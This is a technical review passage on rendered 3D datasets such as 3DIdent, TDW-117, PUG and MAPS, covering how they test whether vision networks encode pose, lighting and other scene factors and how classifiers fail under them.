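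Comparison with an untrained network shows which of their tests are informative. On PUG:SPARE, another set of rendered scenes, probes applied to the summed vectors scored 98% for CLIP and 90% for a network with random weights. The gap was much larger when the sum was used to pick out the right scene from all the candidates, with CLIP scoring 93% and the random network 25%.

According to Uselis and colleagues, the failure to match captions comes from how CLIP builds its object vectors. No simple function of colour and shape reproduces these vectors, so CLIP seems to have learned each combination more or less separately. The image and text encoders then share no rule that would make them agree on a combination they haven't learned.

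Networks that generate text about an image, rather than a single vector, may bind properties to objects differently. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) find that such models link an object's properties through an index for its location that does not depend on what the object is. They trace binding errors directly to failures of this mechanism. This would help explain why crowded scenes are hard, since neighbouring objects have similar locations.

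A single vector can also bind properties in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, and when training included enough of the possible combinations, the networks recognised objects they had never seen. These networks combined properties by multiplication as well as addition. With the numbers above, multiplying each object's properties and adding the results gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for a red cube and a blue sphere, but 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 for a blue cube and a red sphere. CLIP's failure is therefore not a limit of all single-vector networks, although captions from the internet may never cover combinations as evenly as a renderer can.

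## 3DIdent, TDW-117 and networks trained on images with known pose

Researchers can choose the scenes a network is trained on, and they can also choose which images it should treat as related or which factor it should predict. They can then use the exact labels to check what else the network has encoded. Zimmermann and colleagues chose which images counted as related so they could test their theorem about contrastive learning, one of the main ways to train a vision network without labels.

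### What contrastive training recovers

Contrastive training uses pairs of related images, usually two altered versions of the same photograph. The network learns to give the two images of a pair similar features and to give unrelated images different ones. Let h be the features of an image, h̃ those of its partner, and h₁ to h_M those of M unrelated images, all scaled to the same length. The loss is the average over many pairs of

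−log [ exp(h · h̃ / τ) / ( exp(h · h̃ / τ) + Σᵢ exp(h · hᵢ / τ) ) ]

The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ = 1, the feature vectors have length 1 and there is one unrelated image. If the network gives all three images the same features, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the two partner images have the same features and the unrelated image's features are perpendicular to theirs, the loss falls to 0.31.

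The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The factor values z form a vector of length 1, and the dataset covers the sphere of such vectors evenly.
- The partner's factors z̃ lie near z, with a probability proportional to exp(κ z · z̃). A larger κ keeps partners closer together.
- The renderer g is injective, so different factor values never give the same image.
- The network is differentiable and flexible enough, and it reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of unrelated images.

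The features h(z) of an image with factors z are then a rotated or mirrored copy of z, multiplied by a constant. A linear probe could recover every factor from them perfectly, although each coordinate of h(z) may mix several factors.

The proof has three steps:

1. Because the factors cover the sphere evenly, the sum over very many unrelated images approximates an integral over all factor values. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between two distributions of partners. The true one is proportional to exp(κ z · z̃), and the one that the network implies is proportional to exp(h(z) · h(z̃) / τ).
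2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Their exponents then have to match, so h(z) · h(z̃) = τκ z · z̃ for every pair.
3. Dot products determine all lengths and angles. A map that preserves them up to a constant factor can only rotate or mirror the sphere and change its size.

Because the pairs give the network extra information, the result doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem for learning from single images.

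A second version of the theorem also removes the mixing. The factors fill a box instead of a sphere, and a distance replaces the dot product in both the loss and the distribution of partners. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, training recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale, because rotating the factors changes that distance. A step of (1, 0) has length 1 by this measure, but rotating it by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.41. Its Euclidean length stays at 1, so Euclidean distance can't be used to distinguish the original axes from rotated ones.

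### Ten factors of a teapot

Zimmermann and colleagues built 3DIdent to test the theorem on complex images. Each image shows a teapot above a coloured ground, lit by a coloured spotlight. The ten factors are the teapot's position in three directions, its three rotation angles, the spotlight's position on a half-circle, and the hues of the teapot, the ground and the spotlight. The researchers sampled the values uniformly from continuous ranges instead of a grid, and rendered 250,000 images for training and 25,000 for testing. The images are 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers. Rendering them in Blender with an adapted version of CLEVR's code took about 150 hours on one graphics card, or roughly two seconds per image.

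Besides the teapot's lack of rotational symmetry, two choices help make the renderer injective. Each rotation angle covers only half a turn, so the two ends of its range give different orientations. The teapot's colour is also more saturated than the ground's, so the two can be told apart when their hues match.

Zimmermann and colleagues paired each image by sampling factor values close to its own and choosing the existing image whose factors were nearest to the sample. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs and scored it by the R² of linear probes and by a mean correlation. The mean correlation matches each factor with one coordinate, so it is high only if each factor has its own coordinate. The last row gives results for a network trained directly on the labels.

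| How partners differ | Space of the network's output | R² | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Laplace distribution | Box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Normal distribution | Unbounded | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Normal distribution | Sphere | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Random crops and colour changes | Sphere | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| (trained on labels) | Unbounded | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only the first row meets the assumptions for recovery up to a linear map. A linear map from the raw pixels reaches an R² of 0.05, so the network had to invert most of the rendering process. The comparison does not include an untrained ResNet-18, which would have been a stricter baseline.

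Breaking an assumption sometimes does little harm. In the second row, the loss assumes a normal distribution while the partners follow a Laplace distribution, and the scores barely change. In the third row, the network still encodes the factors but mixes them, as the theory predicts for Euclidean distance. The theory doesn't guarantee separate factors in the first row either. Zimmermann and colleagues think the box itself is responsible for the separation there, since its sides line up with the factors.

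The last two contrastive rows matter more for networks in ordinary use. Most of these scale their features to a fixed length, which places the features on a sphere, and train on pairs made by altering images. A box of factors doesn't fit onto a sphere without distortion, and R² drops to 0.66. When the pairs are made with random crops and colour changes, it drops to 0.46. The theorem shows that contrastive training can recover all the factors of a scene, but the usual method recovered less than half of their variance, even from pictures of a single teapot.

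### Which factors survive data augmentation

Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the low score in the last contrastive row to a mismatch between the distribution the loss assumes and the one the alterations produce. A more specific reason is that cropping moves the teapot within the picture and colour changes alter its hue. The network has to give both versions of a picture similar features, so it learns to ignore position and hue.

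This is the subject of a theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the factors into content, which is always the same for both images of a pair, and the rest, which may change. Training minimises

E‖h − h̃‖² − H(h)

where H is the entropy of the features, a measure of how widely they spread. The contrastive loss approaches a loss of this kind as the number of unrelated images grows. The theorem states that the features then contain all the information about content and none of their own about the other factors. If the features depended on a factor that can change, some pairs would have different features and the first term would be above zero. If they merged two different contents, they would spread less widely than they could.

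The theorem requires a smooth, invertible renderer, continuous factors, and some chance that each non-content factor changes within a pair. The factors don't have to be independent. Content may influence the other factors, just as being a cow affects an animal's chance of standing on grass.

For their test, von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent, which adds a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head to the teapot. They also made the factors depend on one another. Each class has its own typical rotation. An object's position depends on its class and the spotlight's position. Its hue depends on its class and, for hares and dragons, on the hues of the background and the spotlight. Hares tend to take the average of those two hues, as camouflage, while dragons tend to stand out.

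Because class is linked to other factors, such as rotation and hue, a network that encodes only the class can still partly predict them. The published distributions imply that, if the seven classes are equally common, class alone explains 28% of the variance of each rotation angle and about 30% of the variance of the object's hue. Scores near 0.3 for rotation and hue are therefore not evidence that a network encodes them.

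The table shows what information the features retained after contrastive training on different kinds of pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made "image" pairs by altering the finished picture, as people do with photographs, and "scene" pairs by changing the factors, which requires a renderer. The class column gives accuracy, with chance at 0.14, and the other columns give R² for a nonlinear probe.

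| What differs within a pair | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Image: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image: large crops and colours | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
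| Image: small crops and colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Scene: hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Scene: positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Scene: rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

With small crops alone, the network learned nothing in the table except the background's hue. Two small crops of one picture may show different parts of the object, or none of it, but they nearly always share a background colour, which is enough to match them. Changing the colours removes this shortcut. Only the combination of crops and colour changes made the class easy to read, and the same combination works best on ImageNet. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the experiment on MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm and found a similar trend, with some caveats.

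They conclude that crops and colour changes together isolate class as the only content, but the table doesn't support this. With large crops and colour changes, rotation scores 0.74, the highest value in its column and far above the 0.28 that class alone can explain. So the combination that is best for recognising objects kept a good deal of information about their pose. This fits Lindsey and Issa's finding that training typically makes networks less invariant to pose.

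The scene pairs depart from the theorem in the opposite direction, with the features losing information they should keep. When only the hues change, rotation is content and should be retained, but it scores no higher than class alone would explain. The spotlight's hue should likewise be retained when only positions or only rotations change, but it scores 0.00. Much of the missing information about rotation was still present one layer earlier, where rotation scored about 0.7. The theorem describes a perfectly trained network with unlimited data, which real training evidently does not achieve.

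### Networks that only report where an object is

Training on pose labels is a more direct way to make a network encode pose. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report an object's position or rotation and compared them with networks trained to name its category. They wanted to know whether the ventral stream is specialised for recognising objects. The ventral stream is a series of areas in the primate brain that runs from the first visual area, V1, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Most of its leading models are networks trained on categories.

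TDW-117 has 1.3 million images of 548 object models in 117 categories. The images come from ThreeDWorld, a program based on the Unity game engine. Each image shows one object in a random pose in one of ten indoor and outdoor settings, under a random sky. The labels give the object's horizontal and vertical position, its distance, three rotation angles, its category and the exact model. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, so any differences between them beyond random variation come from which labels they were trained to predict.

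Xie and colleagues compared the networks with the brain using Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks. For each brain area, it finds the network layer whose features best predict recorded neural responses through a linear map, then scores the predictions on new images. A separate behaviour score measures how closely the network's answers in categorisation tasks match those of primates. Each row of the table gives averages over five ResNet-50s.

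| Trained to report | Outputs | V1 | IT | Mean of four areas | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.279 | 0.472 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 2 | 0.283 | 0.480 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.302 | 0.460 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.285 | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| Category, on ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.416 |
| Nothing (untrained) | – | 0.212 | 0.246 | 0.238 | 0.020 |

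A network trained to estimate only distance predicts neural responses almost as well as one trained on 117 categories. The three spatial networks improve on the untrained baseline by 93% to 96% as much as the category network does across the four areas, and by 84% to 92% as much in IT, the area most closely associated with recognising objects. Training on photographs still gives better predictions for IT than any training on the renders.

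So success at predicting neurons is weak evidence that the ventral stream evolved for naming objects. Xie and colleagues also found that networks predicted the neurons better as they improved at their spatial task during training, as researchers had previously reported for categories. But the comparison with category networks depends partly on the benchmark. On five other sets of IT recordings, smaller ResNet-18s trained on spatial factors did significantly worse than category networks on two and better on one. They also match primate behaviour poorly, though the behavioural test concerns categories and so favours networks trained on categories.

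Two networks can score equally because they have learned the same features or because the score is too coarse to separate them, so Xie and colleagues compared the networks directly using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how closely the pattern of similarities among 2,000 test images in one network matches the pattern in another, and it ignores rotations of the features. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than networks with the same target and different random starting weights. They diverged in the last few layers, and those trained to predict rotation diverged most.

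### Why a network encodes factors it doesn't have to report

Xie and colleagues suggest that the networks become similar because all the factors vary in the training images, whichever one the network is trained to predict. If a network is trained to predict distance, its training images also vary in category, position and rotation. The network might become insensitive to these other factors, or it might encode them without being trained to predict them.

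To find out which, they made versions of the dataset with less variation. One has a single category, and in another the object is always in the centre of the image. They trained networks on the full and reduced versions, then probed each layer for the factor that the reduced version held fixed. Networks trained on images of 117 categories encoded category better in their intermediate layers than networks trained on images of one, even though both were trained to estimate only distance, position or rotation. Varying the position likewise improved the encoding of position, except in the last two layers of networks trained to name categories, where it made the features more invariant to position.

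The different losses explain why this result differs from Causal3DIdent, where varying a factor often led the network to discard it. Contrastive training penalises a network if its features change with a factor that differs within a pair. A network trained to estimate distance is not penalised for encoding category, and may even need to encode it. All objects in TDW-117 have the same length along their longest side, so apparent size is a good clue to distance, but a bottle seen end-on looks smaller than one seen from the side. Correcting for this requires some information about the object's shape and rotation.

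The category experiment has a confound, however. The dataset with one category also contains far fewer object shapes, and a probe for category has to use images of objects that the network has never seen. The network's poorer score may therefore reflect unfamiliar shapes in general. The position experiment avoids this problem because both datasets contain the same objects. Xie and colleagues describe variation as only part of the explanation and leave the size of its effect open.

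### Sequences in which one factor moves

The pairs in 3DIdent show a scene before and after a change, while a video also shows how fast and in which direction a factor is changing. Zenke Lab's *TLT12* contains 32-frame videos rendered in Blender, with 120 objects from 12 categories of ShapeNet, a database of 3D models. Its ten factors are similar to 3DIdent's: three rotation angles, three directions of movement, the floor's hue, the spotlight's hue, and two spotlight angles. In each video, one or more factors change smoothly while the others stay fixed.

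When the pose in each image is known, researchers can test a network's features separately for invariance and for equivariance, which means that features change predictably with a factor such as pose. A network needs invariant features to recognise the same mug from every side, and equivariant ones to track how the mug is turning.

Factors with limited ranges reverse when they reach the end, so their stored rates of change can be wrong for part of a sequence. Hues and full turns wrap around instead. For example, an object that can tilt between −22.5° and 22.5° might start upright and tilt at a rate of 45° per sequence. It reaches its limit halfway through and tilts back, but the stored rate is still +45°. A network that correctly encodes the return movement would appear to be wrong if the probe was trained on the stored rate. The factor values for each frame are exact, so Zenke Lab recommends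 calculating the rate from those of neighbouring frames.

Mesh defects can also reveal a factor's value. About 98% of ShapeNet models contain duplicated surfaces, and where the two copies have different materials, patches flicker on and off as the object turns. A network could use this flicker to detect rotation. The TLT12 generator can remove the duplicates before rendering.

The dataset accompanies *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* by Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), which studies how the brain might learn from moving images. Their network encodes each frame, combines the encodings over time, and predicts the encoding of a later frame without reconstructing any pixels. For comparison, they trained the same network to produce the same output for successive frames, which rewards invariance.

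One experiment used 5.7 hours of video in which one of eight cartoon animals moves and turns at a constant speed and bounces off the walls. After predictive training, linear probes could recover the animal's identity, position, velocity, orientation and speed of turning from the network's features. They did much better than on an untrained network and almost as well as on one trained with labels. After invariance training, which pushes the network to give the same output from frame to frame, the probes could still recover identity and position, but not velocity, orientation or speed of turning.

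The editors of eLife call the evidence incomplete on whether the method supports both invariance and equivariance. In the published reviews, one reviewer objects that the animals' movements are extremely predictable. When movement is uncertain, as in most natural video, predictive networks tend to rely on invariant features, and the study's own scores on natural video are lower. Another reviewer suspects that the invariance training failed because of which images it forced apart, not because of the objective itself. TLT12's images are more complex than the cartoons, with shadows and 3D rotation, but its factors also change at constant rates between reversals. Testing the objection about predictability would require sequences in which a factor changes speed or direction at random.

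## PUG, MAPS and ImageNet classes rendered in 3D

Researchers trained most of the networks in the last section on the same kind of renders they tested them on. Vision networks in everyday use are mostly trained on photographs, and many can only output one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To find out which factors such a classifier depends on, a researcher needs renders of objects from those classes, such as school buses and strawberries. The renders also have to be realistic enough that the researcher can attribute a wrong answer to the factor being tested rather than to the graphics.

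### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues did this in 2018 with their 30 vehicles and street objects. Besides drawing whole poses at random, they changed one part of the pose at a time. For each object they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, drew 100 new values for a single parameter, and counted how often the answer became wrong. They also recorded the smallest change that caused an error. These are the medians across objects:

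| Parameter changed | Wrong answers | Smallest harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning around the vertical axis) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

When Inception-v3 was confidently wrong about a pose, AlexNet and ResNet-50 were wrong too in more than 99% of cases. Training AlexNet on the difficult poses taught it to recognize the 30 objects used in training from odd angles, but little of this carried over to other objects from the same classes. Its error on random poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for the training objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% for seven others.

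To check that the failures weren't limited to renders, they collected photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered their own objects in matching poses. Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs of unusual poses, and about 55% of those matched to photographs that looked ordinary. So the renders reproduce failures caused by pose, but not all the failures caused by something else in a photograph.

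Accuracy under bright, medium and dark lighting typically differed by 2.3 percentage points, so brightness seemed to matter little. But accuracy on random poses was only about 3%, so lighting could not have lowered it much.

### PUG: ImageNet, one factor at a time

Thirty objects from traffic scenes cover few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *PUG*, by Bordes and colleagues, includes a set called PUG: ImageNet with 724 objects from 151 classes, rendered in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. For every object there are 64 backgrounds, 18 camera angles, 18 orientations of the object, 6 sizes, 9 surface textures and 7 colours of light. Each image changes one of these factors and leaves the others at their defaults, so there are 122 images per object and 88,328 in total. Rendering every combination would take about 7.8 million images per object.

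This design makes it easy to compare many factors, but it can't detect interactions between them. A network might recognize an upside-down bus and a bus in a museum, but fail to recognize an upside-down bus in a museum.

Here are the percentages of images that five networks classified correctly while the named factor varied. ViT-L and Swin-B are transformers trained with labels.

| Network | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background | Coloured light |
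|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

Tipping an object sideways lowers accuracy much more than turning it around its vertical axis, as it did for Inception-v3. Changing the object's size has a fairly mild effect. The very low scores under coloured light combine the effect of the colours with the effect of the background, because the light varied only in an opera house scene called "Opera", whereas size, texture and pose varied on plain salt flats. One of the seven lights is white, so the accuracy under that light alone would separate the two effects.

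Even under the mildest factor, ResNet-50 scores 38%, less than half its score on photographs. Some of that gap comes from the objects themselves. A ResNet-101 got every soccer ball right and never recognised a submarine, a shirt or a loupe. Bordes and colleagues argue that if a network recognises a class at least once, its failures on that class are probably due to the changed factors. This check is lenient, because each class has about five objects and hundreds of images. A network can pass by recognising one object in one image, which is little evidence that it can recognise the other four. It is therefore safer to compare the columns with each other than with the photographs.

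They also found no significant correlation between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their accuracy under any of the factors. The published p-values imply that they compared nine networks, in which case a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The correlation for camera roll was 0.61. Nine networks are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, but a better ImageNet score does not guarantee better accuracy under the factors. For example, a ViT-B with 84.3% accuracy on photographs did worse than Swin-B on every factor.

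### Animals and captions

The largest fully crossed set in the family is PUG: Animals, with 215,040 images. Besides the tests of unseen combinations described earlier, Bordes and colleagues used it to test whether changing one factor moves a network's features in a consistent direction. They subtracted the features of a penguin in a village square from those of the same penguin in a restaurant, did the same for a cat, and computed the cosine between the two differences. If the features were a sum of one part for the animal and one for the background, the differences would be identical and the cosine would be 1.

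For the image features of nine vision-language networks, the average cosine was 0.78 for background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Background probably has a higher cosine partly because it fills most of the picture. The cosines for the features of matching captions were higher, at 0.87, 0.81 and 0.71. Between images and captions, they were low for all three factors. Enlarging the penguin in the picture and writing "big" in its caption move the image and caption vectors in nearly unrelated directions (a cosine of 0.04), although these networks learned by matching pictures to captions.

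They also trained a ResNet-50 with some backgrounds missing, then added the missing backgrounds for 10 or 20 of the 70 animals. To their surprise, accuracy on the remaining animals dropped. This is probably because a background that appears only behind certain animals becomes a clue to those animals, much as colour became a clue to shape in CLEVR's restricted training set. The same procedure helped when they used textures instead of backgrounds.

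PUG: SPAR tests whether vision-language networks can recognise positions and attributes. It has 43,560 images of one or two animals in 10 settings. In the strictest version of the test, the network chooses between the correct caption and one with the positions or colours swapped, so guessing would score 50%. Ten networks scored between 47% and 52% on whether a single animal was on the left or the right, and between 53% and 56% when there were two animals.

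The networks were much better at naming what is in the picture, so the problem isn't a failure to recognize the animals. The best network named a single animal correctly 94% of the time on the salt flats, compared with 78% across all ten settings.

PUG: AR4T has about 250,000 rendered training images whose captions describe positions and attributes. After fine-tuning on them, a CLIP network improved from 57% to 65% on ARO, a benchmark of relations in photographs, but stayed near chance on left and right in PUG: SPAR. Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, such as grass eating a horse, so a network can reject them without using the image. That doesn't work in PUG: SPAR, where an elephant is as plausible on the left as on the right. All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

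### How MAPS prepares its meshes

PUG: ImageNet is a fixed collection of images with a few values per factor. MAPS, which Galella and colleagues released in May 2026, instead provides 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes and a program that renders them in Blender on demand. The user chooses the values of nine factors, all of them continuous:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Camera azimuth | 0° to 360° |
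| Camera elevation | 0° to 180° |
| Camera distance | 1 to 8 |
| Camera roll | 0° to 360° |
| Light azimuth | 0° to 360° |
| Light elevation | 0° to 180° |
| Light power | 0.1 to 1 |
| Background hue | 0° to 360° |
| Background saturation | 0 to 1 |

The object always stands at the origin with its own materials, lit by one lamp, in front of a plain colour.

The meshes come from Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models. Galella and colleagues searched it by hand for every ImageNet class and noted up to eight photorealistic models for each. They kept only those with licences that permit any reuse (PUG's licence excludes commercial use), and removed models that were made by generative AI or whose creators had opted out of AI use. Then they inspected each file, deleted display stands and other scenery, and split files that contained several objects.

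MAPS includes a larger share of ImageNet's man-made things than of its animals. It covers more than 80% of the classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of the mammals, mainly because ImageNet has 118 dog breeds and MAPS includes five. More specific classes are generally less likely to be included. The odds fall by about 24% with each level down in WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet takes its classes.

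Downloaded models differ in size, position and orientation. Galella and colleagues therefore align every mesh before rendering:

1. They measure the box around the mesh and take its longest side as the length, the next as the width and the shortest as the height. This suits a car but would lay an obelisk on its side.
2. They turn the heavier end down, judging weight by where the vertices are.
3. They use the first mesh of each class as a reference. If another mesh matches it better when turned by 180°, they turn it, so that front and back agree within the class.
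4. A person checks every mesh and corrects the remaining errors by hand.

Centring uses the surface of the mesh. If face f has area A_f and centre c_f, the centre of the object is

c = Σ A_f c_f / Σ A_f

An average over vertices would be simpler but would depend on how the artist built the model. A car's wheels may contain half of its vertices, and they would pull the centre towards the ground. Weighting by area avoids this. The program then multiplies all coordinates by

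s = 0.5 / max ‖v − c‖

where the maximum runs over all vertices v. The farthest point of every object now lies exactly 0.5 from the centre.

This makes objects roughly equal in length, but not in the area they cover in the image. At the same camera distance, a ball of diameter 1 covers an area of 0.79 from any side, while a bar of length 1 and width 0.05 covers at most 0.05, about one sixteenth as much.

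### Searching for a view that a network recognises

A mesh can look right to a person and still be useless for testing a classifier, if the classifier never recognises it. Galella and colleagues therefore searched, for each mesh, for some setting of the nine factors at which a network names it correctly. Blender doesn't report how the image changes with each factor, so they used CMA-ES, a search method that needs no gradients:

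1. Draw several settings from a Gaussian distribution over the nine factors. (The paper gives six per round, though the formula it quotes gives ten.)
2. Render them and compute the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
3. Shift and reshape the Gaussian towards the settings that scored best, and draw again.
4. Stop as soon as the network's top answer is correct. Otherwise give up after 100 rounds and start again elsewhere, up to ten times.

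The search succeeded for 98.6% of the meshes with AlexNet and 99.5% with ResNet-50 and with the transformer ViT-B/16. It typically took seven rounds with ViT-B/16. Five meshes failed with all three networks, mostly elongated objects such as a bullet train, a steam locomotive and a chain. Like the bar above, they cover few pixels even with the camera at its minimum distance of 1. When Galella and colleagues let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

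The search establishes less than the percentages suggest, because it looks for renders that the classifier labels correctly. Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects in random poses, and Inception-v3 produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels at least once. When they searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, they succeeded in 92% of trials for the median target, although they only chose targets that had already come up often. A directed search can evidently find poses in which a classifier gives a bus many different labels, so finding a render of a scarf that is labeled correctly is modest evidence that the mesh represents a scarf well.

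For example, in the sensitivity analysis below, which uses only validated meshes, no network recognised a scarf in any of the sampled images. Searching for wrong labels in the same way would provide the missing control. The validation would be convincing if this took far more rounds than searching for correct labels. Still, the short searches and visual inspection suggest that most of the meshes are fine.

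### Regressing the decision margin

For the analysis, Galella and colleagues chose 100 classes, five from each of 20 groups such as furniture, fruit and fish. They rendered 5,000 images of each validated mesh in these classes and ran them through 20 networks trained on ImageNet.

A grid is impractical with nine factors, since even three values per factor would require 3⁹ = 19,683 images per mesh. Latin hypercube sampling instead spreads a fixed number of images evenly across each factor's range. To draw N samples, it divides the range of each factor into N equal slices and uses every slice exactly once, in an order shuffled separately for each factor. With four samples and two factors, the slices might be (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 2). With 5,000 samples, each factor takes 5,000 different values, and the independent shuffles leave the factors almost uncorrelated.

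Whether an answer is right or wrong is a coarse measure, so the regression uses the decision margin. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest one. The margin for the correct class c is

y = z_c − max z_i

where the maximum runs over all other classes. Suppose a strawberry gets a logit of 9 for "strawberry" and 6 for "fig", its closest rival. The margin is 3. If a dimmer lamp lowers every logit by 2, the margin is still 3, and the network's answer hasn't changed either. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

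For each network and mesh, a linear regression then predicts the margin from the nine factors, after all variables are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coefficient of −0.5 for distance would mean that moving the camera away by one standard deviation lowers the margin by half a standard deviation. Because the factors are nearly uncorrelated, each coefficient is close to the correlation between the factor and the margin, and its square is roughly the share of the margin's variance that the factor explains linearly. The analysis resembles Aubry and Russell's variance split, but applies to the network's output instead of its features.

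Angles that go full circle enter as a cosine and a sine, and the two coefficients combine into one number:

|β| = √(β_cos² + β_sin²)

This number doesn't depend on which direction counts as 0°, which is useful because the alignment makes azimuth comparable only within a class.

However, a single cosine and sine can only describe an effect with one peak per turn. If a network recognises a bus equally well from its left and right sides and poorly from the front and back, the margin has two peaks per turn. It is then uncorrelated with both cosine and sine, so the linear regression would show no effect of azimuth. Similarly, a network that fails equally from above and below would show no linear trend with elevation.

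The second regression deals with this by adding the square of each variable and the product of every pair. The square of the cosine peaks twice per turn, as needed for the bus. The added terms increase the number of columns from 13 (five plain factors and four cosine-sine pairs) to 104, some of which are redundant because cos² + sin² is always 1. Galella and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so gives a unique answer despite the redundancy. To score a factor, they sum the absolute coefficients of all the terms that contain it.

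### Distance and elevation

Camera distance had the largest coefficient on average, and margins always shrank as the camera moved away, as expected. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, and the three lighting factors had smaller ones. In the second regression, elevation had a strong quadratic effect, so recognition is worst when the camera is far above or far below the object. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 networks, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 84%.

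Galella and colleagues attribute this to the photographs in ImageNet, which presumably include few distant objects and few views from extreme angles. For distance, a simpler explanation is that the images may contain too little detail to identify the object. An object's area in the image is proportional to 1/distance², so moving the camera from 1 to 8 shrinks the object about 64-fold. An object that filled the image's 224-pixel width would then be 28 pixels wide. The distances are spread evenly, so half of them are above 4.5, where the object has less than a twentieth of its largest area. Rendering the distant object at a higher resolution and cropping the image around it would show whether networks fail because of this lost detail or because they rarely saw small objects in training.

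As in the variance split, the choice of range also affects the ranking. Suppose distance has a coefficient of −0.6 for some mesh, so that it explains 36% of the variance and everything else accounts for 64%. If one halves the range of distances and the slope stays the same, distance contributes 9 units of variance instead of 36, while the rest still contributes 64. Distance now explains 9/73, or 12%, of the variance and its coefficient is −0.35, even though the network is as sensitive to each step of the camera as before.

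Object size in PUG: ImageNet varies over a narrower range than in MAPS, by a factor of 3.2, or about tenfold in area, and it was among the least harmful factors. Alcorn and colleagues moved their objects over a long range, and distance was among the most harmful factors. The finding that distance dominates therefore applies to the range in MAPS, and it doesn't show that networks are generally more sensitive to distance than to other factors.

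The finding on elevation seems more reliable. An angle has a natural range, which leaves researchers less to choose, and tipping an object or raising the camera also hurt performance in both earlier studies. The size of the effect still depends on how elevations are sampled. Those in MAPS are spread evenly over 180°, apparently with level views in the middle, so a third of them are within 30° of looking straight down or straight up. If the camera positions were spread evenly over a sphere, only 13% would be.

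The coefficients for lighting and background are harder to generalise. Light in MAPS varies in direction and strength but not colour, so its small effect doesn't contradict the poor results under coloured light in PUG. The plain backgrounds can show whether a network depends on colour, but not whether it depends on the kind of scene, which mattered a good deal in PUG. Galella and colleagues note that MAPS doesn't yet vary textures, occlusion or surrounding objects. Averages over meshes also give little weight to animals, which make up 20 of the 100 test classes but about 40% of ImageNet.

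### Do ConvNeXt and the transformers fail alike?

The networks shared this pattern but differed in detail. Galella and colleagues put each network's coefficients in a table, with one row per object and one column per factor, and measured the distance between two networks as the square root of the summed squared differences between their tables. AlexNet was far from all the others. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows several design choices from transformers, was closer to the transformers than to older convolutional networks. Galella and colleagues conclude that these design choices matter more than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer.

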